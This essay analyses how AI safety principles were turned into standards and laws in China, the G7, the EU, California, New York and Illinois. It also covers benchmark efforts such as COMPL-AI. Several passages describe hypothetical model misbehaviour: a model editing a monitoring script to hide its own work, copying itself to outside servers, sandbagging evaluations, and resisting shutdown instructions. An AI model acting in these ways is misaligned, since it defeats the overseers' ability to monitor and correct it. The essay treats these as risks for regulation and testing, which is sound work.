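The 2019 terms reached China's standards writers partly through foreign policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) reuses several phrases from the national principles almost word for word, including the aim of promoting humanity's common well-being. It also calls for continuously improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, later wrote its AI safety framework to implement this Initiative.

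TC260 had already warned about frontier risks in a more technical document. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024) requires providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to exercise caution toward AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". The same sentence covers malware and biological and chemical weapons. The document clearly refers to deception by models, but it gives providers no method for detecting it.

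#### The 2024 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) followed in September. It describes a risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which systems acquire outside resources on their own, replicate themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. It lists this among the ethical risks, next to discrimination and challenges to the social order.

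The framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures, but its only countermeasure for uncontrollable AI is a call for efficient emergency management and control measures in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. An electricity company could use such measures to take a faulty system offline, but they would be much less useful against a model that had copied itself to servers the company didn't own.

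TC260 gives more practical advice in its guidelines for users in those sectors. They should regularly audit the controllability of AI systems, keep the systems under human authorisation, and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Controllability, a term from the 2019 principles, thus became something to audit, though the framework includes no method for doing so. Developers should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, which could help if an update made an agent harder to control.

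The framework also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. TC260 lists it alongside interruptions and declining performance as a result of improper use or outside attack in fields such as finance and self-driving cars. A word search would count this passage as coverage of a frontier risk, although it could describe a car with tampered sensors.

The September framework omits deception by models, which TC260 had mentioned in February. Its closest items, hallucinations and unlabelled AI content that people mistake for human work, don't cover an agent that conceals its own mistakes.

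#### The 2025 revision

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that this version added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The new version also warned that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework's principles call for agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

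The remedies are more specific too. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix under which people should keep final authority over decisions, with a human control system at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". Like the OECD's override provision, these work best against misbehaviour that an operator can see. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor Jiang mentions a provision on models that deceive people.

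Version 2.0 remains non-binding guidance. It moved human control from one item in a list of ethical risks to a governing principle, but a company would still need a standard or a law to know what it had to test.

### What the national standard tests

TC260 turned its February 2024 requirements into a national standard, but left out the sentence on long-term risks. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that the sentence had already disappeared from the draft of May 2024. The final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

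- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information

None of the 31 is loss of control, self-replication or deception by models.

This standard has a pass mark, unlike ETSI's clauses on AI security. At least 90% of the outputs a provider samples must be free of all 31 risks. The reference method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each other risk. Providers also need at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and should update their question banks monthly.

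The standard isn't precise about what an agent may do with its permissions. A customer service agent that answered all 2,000 questions acceptably would pass the output test even if it copied itself to a second server when its owner prepared to replace it. Providers must also check models for backdoors and prepare emergency measures, but a backdoor check looks for hidden weaknesses and might not reveal that an agent avoids replacement.

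#### How far the standard binds

The standard is only a recommendation, but Bit Wise suggests it may become binding in practice. Companies submit their test questions, keyword lists and data annotation rules when they apply to offer generative AI services to the public. They usually run the tests themselves, and the authorities then run their own before approving a service. Provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps other companies comply.

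Some rules may have less force than others. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation of the national standard in May 2026. The translation's introduction says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data were hard to enforce.

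#### Standards planned under the framework

TC260 published a draft plan in January 2025 for the standards needed to implement its first framework. Sheehan and Singer found that some standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect by October 2025. These labelling standards don't address deception by models.

A planned standard on classifying and grading AI applications could matter more for frontier risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists the framework's five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard.

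The effect will depend largely on how the drafters define "level of intelligence". If the definition includes abilities such as a model copying itself to another machine, developers will need tests for those abilities. If it relies on a general benchmark score, a developer could grade a model without checking whether it can evade its operator.

A shortage of good methods may hold this work back. In its January 2026 report *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT, a state-linked research institute, warns that AI safety testing is becoming more difficult and that systems of defence are still exploratory. The report also carries the subtitle of the 2019 national principles, "developing responsible AI", but that language hasn't supplied the tests.

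### What the word "controllable" contributed

Some of the framework's wording can be traced to 2019. The foreign ministry used the committee's terms in its Initiative, which TC260 set out to implement, and both "controllability" and "agile governance" reappear in the first version of the framework. TC260 revised the framework after only a year, roughly as the Beijing principles had recommended, though most standards bodies revise their documents eventually.

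The list of threats is harder to trace to the national principles, which mention the risks of more advanced AI but not acquiring resources, self-replication or seeking power. These ideas were already part of the foreign debate. The Asilomar principles of 2017, for example, called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to self-replicate in ways that could rapidly increase their number. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation*, mentions the Asilomar principles in its account of how concern about AI developed. Foreign debate may therefore have influenced the 2019 wording as well as the later framework, which makes it difficult to treat that debate and the national principles as competing causes.

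Timing suggests that newer models were another cause. The 2019 principles called for AI to be "controllable" more than four years before TC260 warned providers about deception and self-replication in February 2024. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and China had taken part in the UK's AI Safety Summit. TC260 released the first draft of its requirements three weeks before the summit, so the summit can't have prompted the document, but it could have influenced later edits.

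Jiang reports that the drafters' preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to advances "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small open-source models that are cheap to deploy. The regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, also says the revision responds to rapid progress in AI, and it describes the goal as "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI. On this account, new models prompted the revision, and the older vocabulary gave officials a familiar way to describe its aim.

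The deletion from the national standard is the best evidence that the wording of early principles did not strongly affect later standards. TC260 removed a sentence naming deception and self-replication even though controllability was a national principle. NIST, which had started from different principles, dropped deceptive behaviour from its generative AI profile at almost the same time. The two bodies may have had different reasons, but having "controllable" in an early text did not keep these topics in China's standard.

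The purpose of the Chinese standard explains the deletion better. Its drafters wrote it mainly to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Questions about self-replication would have done little to help an official check whether a chatbot repeats banned political claims.

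Opposition within the committee is a less convincing explanation. Many organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and Tsinghua University, helped draft both the February requirements and the national standard. Hong Yanqing, one of the main drafters in February, later praised version 2.0 for bringing existential risks into policy. This suggests that some of the experts involved took these risks seriously, though it doesn't show how anyone voted.

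The 2019 wording permitted the framework to cover frontier risks and may have made that coverage easier to justify. There isn't good evidence that the wording prompted TC260 to name the specific threats it did. NIST's provision for deactivating AI systems also shows that a standards body could address control without a Chinese-style principle.

The word's political meaning may have helped in one respect, because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. Officials worried about party authority and researchers worried about losing control of models could therefore support the same passage for different reasons, the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. But they could still disagree about what to test. A model that refuses every banned political question may satisfy the officials, while the researchers would also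 want to know whether it stops when told to.

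## The G7 code, the AI summits and the rules for frontier models

TC260 removed deception and self-replication from China's national standard for generative AI, but European and American legislators wrote frontier risks into law. A second set of general texts, which governments and companies agreed on between October 2023 and May 2024, influenced those laws considerably. Like the 2019 principles, these texts are voluntary and fairly short, but most name specific dangers of advanced models.

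### The second set of general texts

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to take eleven actions. It is meant to "build on the existing OECD AI Principles". Action 1, for example, says testing should help ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks" during their life cycle, which is close to the OECD's principle 1.4. The code also asks developers to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, as the 2019 version of that principle recommended.

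The code then lists seven risks for testers to consider, on which the OECD's text offered little guidance. The list includes weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The seven developers that made promises to the White House in July 2023 had already agreed to look for self-replication, so the G7 may well have taken the item from those promises. The list omits deception by models and loss of control. Developers commit only to "devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", which leaves them free to decide that a risk doesn't apply to their model.

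Days later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers the older principles of human rights, fairness, transparency and human oversight in one paragraph, and the newer risks from the most capable models in the next. The second paragraph warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration mentions deception only as deceptive content, such as a forged video. A statement to the UK Parliament described the discussions more bluntly and listed loss of control among the harms that attendees had found particularly pressing.

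At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable", not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the companies' commitments.

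| Text | Control and self-replication | Deception by models | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | Models that copy themselves or train other models | Not mentioned | Developers, with no threshold required |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned | Left to later work |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No specific risk named | Not mentioned | Each company, in advance and with reasons |
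| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Evading human oversight; "autonomous replication and adaptation" | A way of evading oversight | Governments plan to identify thresholds with companies and others |

The ministers' statement is the most specific of the four about models that act against their operators. It covers a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, meaning both what the model can do and what it tends to do. The ministers also call for more empirical data on highly capable agents, acknowledging that the evidence was still thin.

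The link to the OECD is much weaker in the Seoul texts than in the G7 code. The companies' commitments never mention the OECD principles, though they share some phrases with the G7 code, such as publicly reporting "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The ministers mention transparency, accountability and human oversight, but they could have taken these principles from almost any AI policy text since 2019.

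### How the G7 list entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It based duties on a system's intended purpose, so few applied to a general-purpose model until someone built it into a product such as a hiring tool.

The gap became harder to ignore as such models spread. In December 2022 the member states proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for companies that provide foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. The political agreement of December 2023 kept binding rules but relied heavily on codes of practice to apply them.

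Under the Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, among other conditions. The binding articles don't list which dangers qualify, so on this point they are hardly more specific than the OECD's reference to unreasonable risks.

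The specific dangers appear in the EU's *Recital 110*. According to the recital, "international approaches" have identified them. It doesn't name those approaches, but the wording makes the sources fairly obvious. The recital begins with Bletchley's phrase about misuse and "unintended issues of control", then repeats the G7 list in order, from weapons to an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. Both texts omit the comma after "design" in "weapons development, design acquisition, or use".

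This is stronger evidence of influence than most similarities between principles and standards, because the recital acknowledges that it borrows and even repeats a small mistake from its source. The timing also fits, since negotiators reached agreement about five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

But the G7 code can't have prompted the chapter on general-purpose models, because the Parliament had proposed duties for foundation models four months before the G7 finished its code. The G7 and Bletchley texts probably influenced which risks the recital lists, but the spread of models such as ChatGPT better explains why the chapter exists.

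The OECD's influence is weaker in the recital than in the G7 code. The G7 combined the OECD's language about unreasonable risks with its own list of dangers, and the EU copied the list but not that language.

### What the Code of Practice makes developers assess

The 2025 Code of Practice turns the recital's list into procedures. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every provider signing the safety chapter must assess:

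- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A provider must also look for other systemic risks, but it can conclude that its model doesn't pose them. It can't leave loss of control out of its assessment just because its staff consider the idea far-fetched. Six years earlier, members of the EU's expert group had confined this kind of material to a footnote, though the Code covers loss of control without making any claim about machine consciousness.

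Before assessing loss of control, a provider must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its current model hasn't reached. It then writes scenarios in which people lose control of the model. It gathers outside evidence, such as past incidents, and tests the model. Next, it works out how each scenario might happen and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the results with the tiers and adds a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again.

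The provider sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official see what the model did in some of the tests instead of relying on the provider's summary.

#### Capabilities and propensities

Samwald and colleagues also list 14 capabilities (things a model can do) and 10 propensities (things it tends to do) as possible sources of systemic risk. The Code presents them as two numbered lists, but they are easier to compare when grouped by subject.

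| Subject | Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it | Using its capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive; making things up or obscuring where information came from |
| Control | Evading human oversight; operating autonomously; copying or improving itself, or modifying its own environment | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; "colluding" with other AI systems |
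| Direct harm | Help with weapons; cyberattacks; serious infringement of fundamental rights | Discriminatory bias; acting without regard for the law |
| General ability | Long-term planning; learning new tasks; automating AI research; using tools; controlling physical systems; handling text, images and other kinds of data | Unreliable performance; poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems |

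The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do matters most for deception. Nearly any capable model can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so that ability is weak evidence of whether the model will lie about its own work. A tester has to find out how often it does so unprompted, and under what conditions. The G7 code doesn't draw this distinction or cover any tendency to mislead.

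The G7's item on self-replication is still recognisable in the longer list. The G7 named models that copy themselves or train other models, and the recital repeated this. The Code has one entry on models that replicate or improve themselves and another on automating AI research, and its description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI. In less than two years, drafters expanded half a sentence in a voluntary text into several things for developers to consider.

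Providers use the list when they identify and analyse risks, but it isn't a set of compulsory tests, and they choose which evaluations fit their model. Existing benchmarks cover the list very unevenly, so providers may have to design some tests themselves.

#### Testing a model that may deceive its testers

The Code also requires providers to use techniques that minimise the risk of a model misleading its evaluators, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Providers' evaluation teams need adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for preparing and running tests and analysing the results.

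The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The Commission reads the same phrase differently in the high-risk rules, where, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, it excludes immature research. If the company that built the model behind the hiring agent discussed earlier had signed the Code, it could hardly refuse to use experimental tests for deception.

The model's developer still wouldn't have to investigate every false record, because an agent that misled one recruiter would not be a systemic risk. But if thousands of companies used agents built on the same model, a shared tendency to falsify records could spread quickly, and the developer would have good reason to include it under loss of control. Samwald and colleagues tell providers to consider which systems others may reasonably be expected to build a model into, which partly makes up for the Act's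 separation of models from systems.

The exemption from outside testing is a weaker point in the Code. A provider normally needs independent evaluators, but not if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's criteria. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences, and have no known difference in its propensities that could materially increase the risk. A provider that hadn't looked carefully for a new deceptive tendency might honestly know of no such difference. Its internal evaluations could catch the problem, but the exemption removes an outside check that might help.

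artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and August 2027 as the deadline for models released before August 2025. A provider that refused to sign the Code could try to assess systemic risk without considering loss of control. It would have a weak case, because Recital 110 mentions issues of control and the Commission could point to the Code as evidence of what a reasonable assessment includes.

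### From company frameworks to California's law

American states relied more on what companies were already doing. After Seoul, companies that had not yet published a safety framework were supposed to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Seoul commitments set out the parts of a framework but let companies choose which severe risks to cover. Several frontier developers include loss of control in their safety policies and model documentation, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*.

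*California SB 53* (2025) made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already established frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. They also cited an expert report the governor had commissioned, but not the OECD, the G7 code or the Seoul commitments. The required contents of a framework nevertheless resemble what companies promised in Seoul.

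SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must define and assess thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

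- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Frameworks must also describe how the developer assesses risks from using models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This addition matters because a company may give a model broad access to its own systems months before any customer can use it. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

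#### When deception becomes an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report some deception by their models as a "critical safety incident", though it doesn't require a specific test for deception. An incident counts if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to draw out such deception doesn't count, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid those evaluations.

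Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to help train its successor, and the model edits a monitoring script so that the script no longer flags the model's own work. Under the G7 code, the developer could treat this as a general safety risk, but no item on the code's list describes it. In California, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovery if it met the test of increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code is less clear about a model that a company never intends to sell. It calls for lighter evaluations throughout development but ties the full assessment mainly to putting a model on the market.

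The incident rules are less helpful on loss of control, which the law doesn't define and which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server and the developer shut it down before it hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report this as loss of control. It might have to report it as deception, but only if the model had misled the developer.

The OECD's influence is clearest in the law's definition of an AI model, which uses the OECD's 2023 phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The phrase probably matters little in practice, because computing power and revenue determine which companies have the main duties. Legislators acknowledge in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

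Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises how compliance with the law is checked. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. The criticism is fair because, although SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, someone has to find out that a statement is false, and a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

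### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out differently from SB 53 but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the changes as replacing much of the original text with California's while keeping several provisions. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeat California's statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

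Large developers in New York must therefore assess much the same dangers as those in California. The law firm Davis Polk says both laws require developers to publish frameworks explaining how they approach thresholds for catastrophic risk. The main institutional difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can make rules under it. That office could one day specify what a good assessment of deception includes, without an amendment to the law.

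Illinois also adopted California's list of catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers weapons, serious unsupervised conduct and models that evade control, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It also uses California's description of a deception incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

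The Illinois law's main innovation is a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state required one when the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Both the audits and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

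| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Catastrophic risks | Weapons, serious unsupervised conduct, evading control | Nearly identical definition | The same list |
| Distinctive feature | First of the three laws | New state office with power to make rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model. If a framework promised monthly tests for deception and the company ran them twice a year, a competent auditor should discover this. But if the framework contained only a superficial test, the company could follow it and still receive a good report. The audit addresses much of the criticism of California's enforcement, but it doesn't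 establish whether the thresholds are strict enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a single national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national compliance standard, because developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine is more convincing on which risks developers must assess, since the laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. "Patchwork" better describes the rules on reporting deadlines and audits.

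### The reporting framework for the G7 code

The G7 code is not legally binding, so its drafters promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* dates the OECD's public consultation to July 2024. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. Under the framework, organisations voluntarily complete a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

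The company reports make it easier to compare the procedures that developers say they have, but they are much less useful for comparing models, because each company describes its tests in its own terms. A company can explain at length how it attacks its models to find flaws without stating how often a model deceived its testers. The reports also depend on the companies' own accounts, whereas Illinois will have an outsider compare such accounts with internal records.

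The code's limited list of risks may also affect companies' answers. Companies can report on deception or loss of control, but one that keeps strictly to the seven listed risks could leave out both. The G7's drafters called the code a living document and promised to review it, so they could add either risk without replacing the code. The OECD acts here as an administrator. It already had staff, member governments and experience with voluntary reporting, and these may have helped the G7 more than any sentence in the 2019 principles.

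### Whether the older principles helped

There is no sign that the older principles delayed these rules. The G7 named self-replication as a risk in October 2023, before the OECD revised its principles in May 2024. On overriding AI systems, Bletchley influenced the OECD's revision rather than the reverse.

The OECD principles may have helped the G7 reach agreement. All seven governments had already accepted them, and a code presented as an extension of them was probably easier to sign than a new one. This would fit Sunstein's view that people can act together without settling their deeper disagreements. But no public drafting record shows that any government signed for this reason, and the Bletchley Declaration won broader support without mentioning the OECD.

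Legislators mostly bypassed the older principles when addressing frontier risks. The EU wrote a new chapter for general-purpose models instead of stretching the high-risk rules, and the American states built on company frameworks. In both cases the law regulates developers partly by how much computing power they use, a test absent from the 2019 principles. A regulator can apply this test before anyone knows what customers will do with a model, which avoids the problem of intended purpose.

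The newer general texts didn't automatically change technical guidance either. On 22 May 2024 the United States joined the Seoul ministerial statement, which names deception as a way for models to evade oversight. Two months later NIST still left deceptive behaviour out of its final generative AI profile. Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines also joined the statement, yet in January 2025 the expanded ASEAN guide left control of advanced models for future consideration.

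The European case went further because the AI Act called for a code of practice to fill in the details. The code's drafters cited Recital 110 and the "international approaches" behind it when they chose the four risks. That citation is the best evidence so far that a general text prompted coverage of a frontier risk. But California covered loss of control without citing the G7 or Bletchley, so the European drafters might have included it anyway.

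#### Whether the newer texts are less vague

The newer texts are more specific about which risks to look for, but not much more specific about how much risk to accept. The OECD rules out "unreasonable" risks. Companies at Seoul promised to avoid "intolerable" ones, and the EU's Code allows "acceptable" ones, but these terms are just as hard to apply as the OECD's.

The figures in the state laws measure the size of a possible disaster but not its probability, so they are less precise than they look. Two developers could both conclude that a model might cause 50 deaths by evading control, but one might put the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. The laws require both developers to assess the risk and explain their approach, but set no probability at which they must stop.

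The newer rules do improve procedure. Developers must choose thresholds before they know a model's results, so it is harder to adjust them afterwards, and in Europe they must explain to a regulator why they went ahead. Naming a risk also makes it easier to notice when a company says nothing about it. A company that signs the EU's Code has to describe where it looked for loss of control, how it tested for it and what the model did.

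A named list can become outdated too. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and companies and auditors will build their procedures around it. Yet a company could lose control of its models gradually, as its staff became less able to check the models' work, without any single incident that harmed more than 50 people. Three legislatures might have to amend their laws to cover that clearly.

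## How principles are turned into tests, and what the tests miss

Even when a law names a risk such as loss of control, someone must still choose the tests. Testers can't observe "robustness" or "oversight" directly, so they measure a proxy, such as how often a model answers correctly when a question contains spelling mistakes. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Act rests on the assumption that every requirement has an accurate metric. Two groups of researchers have tried to connect the rules with actual metrics, one by looking for benchmarks that match the Act's principles and the other by checking which dangers listed in the EU's Code of Practice are covered by popular benchmarks.

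### From six principles to a score

In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for checking language models against the AI Act. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) groups the benchmarks under six of the seven ethical principles that the Act's Recital 27 takes from the EU's 2019 guidelines. It omits the seventh, accountability, because the recital names it without defining it.

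They collected the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models and turned them into properties that AI researchers already study. They then placed each property under a principle and looked for existing benchmarks. For robustness, the steps were:

1. **Principle.** Recital 27 calls for technical robustness and safety.
2. **Legal duty.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness in high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk.
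3. **Technical requirement.** The researchers called this "robustness and predictability".
4. **Benchmarks.** They took MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and changed the spelling, dialect or phrasing to see whether the model's performance dropped. Other tests checked whether it contradicted itself.
5. **Score.** GPT-4 Turbo, one of 12 models they tested, scored 0.90 out of 1.

GPT-4 Turbo also scored 0.77 for resistance to cyberattacks. Its score for the whole principle of technical robustness and safety was the average of the two scores, 0.83.

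#### Human agency and oversight

Under the first principle, AI systems should work in a way that can be "appropriately controlled and overseen by humans". Guldimann and colleagues did not turn this into a technical requirement for models, because they read it as an informal demand on society and on complete AI systems. Their results therefore cover only five principles. AI Verify's original software doesn't test human oversight either, and leaves it to a checklist.

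The researchers' reading has some merit, because an off-switch usually belongs to the software around a model, and they had access only to models. But whether a model tries to get around the off-switch depends partly on the model. A tester could give it a job in a simulated office, tell it halfway through to stop, and count how often it carries on. The principle's wording would support such a test, but the researchers' interpretation and their decision to test models in isolation excluded it.

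The researchers did use one clause of Article 14, the Act's article on human oversight. The clause says overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly. They placed it under transparency and tested whether a model's confidence in its answers matched how often it was right. They wrote no test for the article's provisions on overriding and stopping a system.

Leaving oversight to be tested in the complete system is risky if nobody tests it there either. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes users who are expected to supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do it well, and calls for the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight. If the model's developer leaves oversight to the deployer, who leaves it to an office worker, that worker may be the first to find out whether the agent accepts correction.

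#### Two meanings of corrigibility

Guldimann and colleagues listed corrigibility as a third requirement under robustness and safety. In AI safety research, a corrigible system is usually one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

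COMPL-AI's corrigibility comes from Article 7 of the AI Act, which sets out what to consider when adding new uses to the high-risk list, including whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". There, "corrigible" refers to whether the results of a decision can be repaired, not whether a system accepts correction.

An agent can easily accept correction but produce results that are hard to reverse, or the other way around. Suppose a tax office uses an agent to send penalty notices. The agent stops as soon as an official tells it to, but 4,000 people have already received a notice. Another agent edits a report and ignores three instructions to stop, but the office can restore the old version with one click. The second agent looks better by the standard of Article 7.

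Guldimann and colleagues tested neither kind of corrigibility. They found no clear technical definition or measurable benchmark, noted that much depends on the rest of the system, and called for more research. Carey and Everitt had published a formal definition of one variant, "shutdown instructability", the year before, and proved that an agent with this property shuts down appropriately and avoids harming its user. But one published definition does not establish agreement, and testers cannot work out what to ask a chatbot from a proof about a mathematically described agent.

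Corrigibility has no benchmark, so it doesn't count toward the average score for "technical robustness and safety". GPT-4 Turbo would still have scored 0.83 if it had resisted every attempt to correct it.

#### A duty narrow enough to test

COMPL-AI does test for one kind of deception. For the disclosure duty in Article 50, the researchers wrote 74 scenarios in which someone asks the model, sometimes misleadingly, whether it is human. Claude 3 Opus denied being human every time, but Yi-34B did so in 36% of the scenarios.

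A model that passes this test may still lie about its work. But the researchers could write the test easily because the duty was specific. There is one fact to disclose, and a wrong answer is obvious. Recital 27 contains nothing as specific about control for them to test.

Guldimann and colleagues caution that nobody can use the scores to say firmly whether a model complies with the Act until official standards exist.

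### Counting what popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. It then studied five of those benchmarks in detail, along with Humanity's Last Exam, which was added to see whether a newer benchmark did better.

| Benchmark | What it mainly contains | Questions |
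|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
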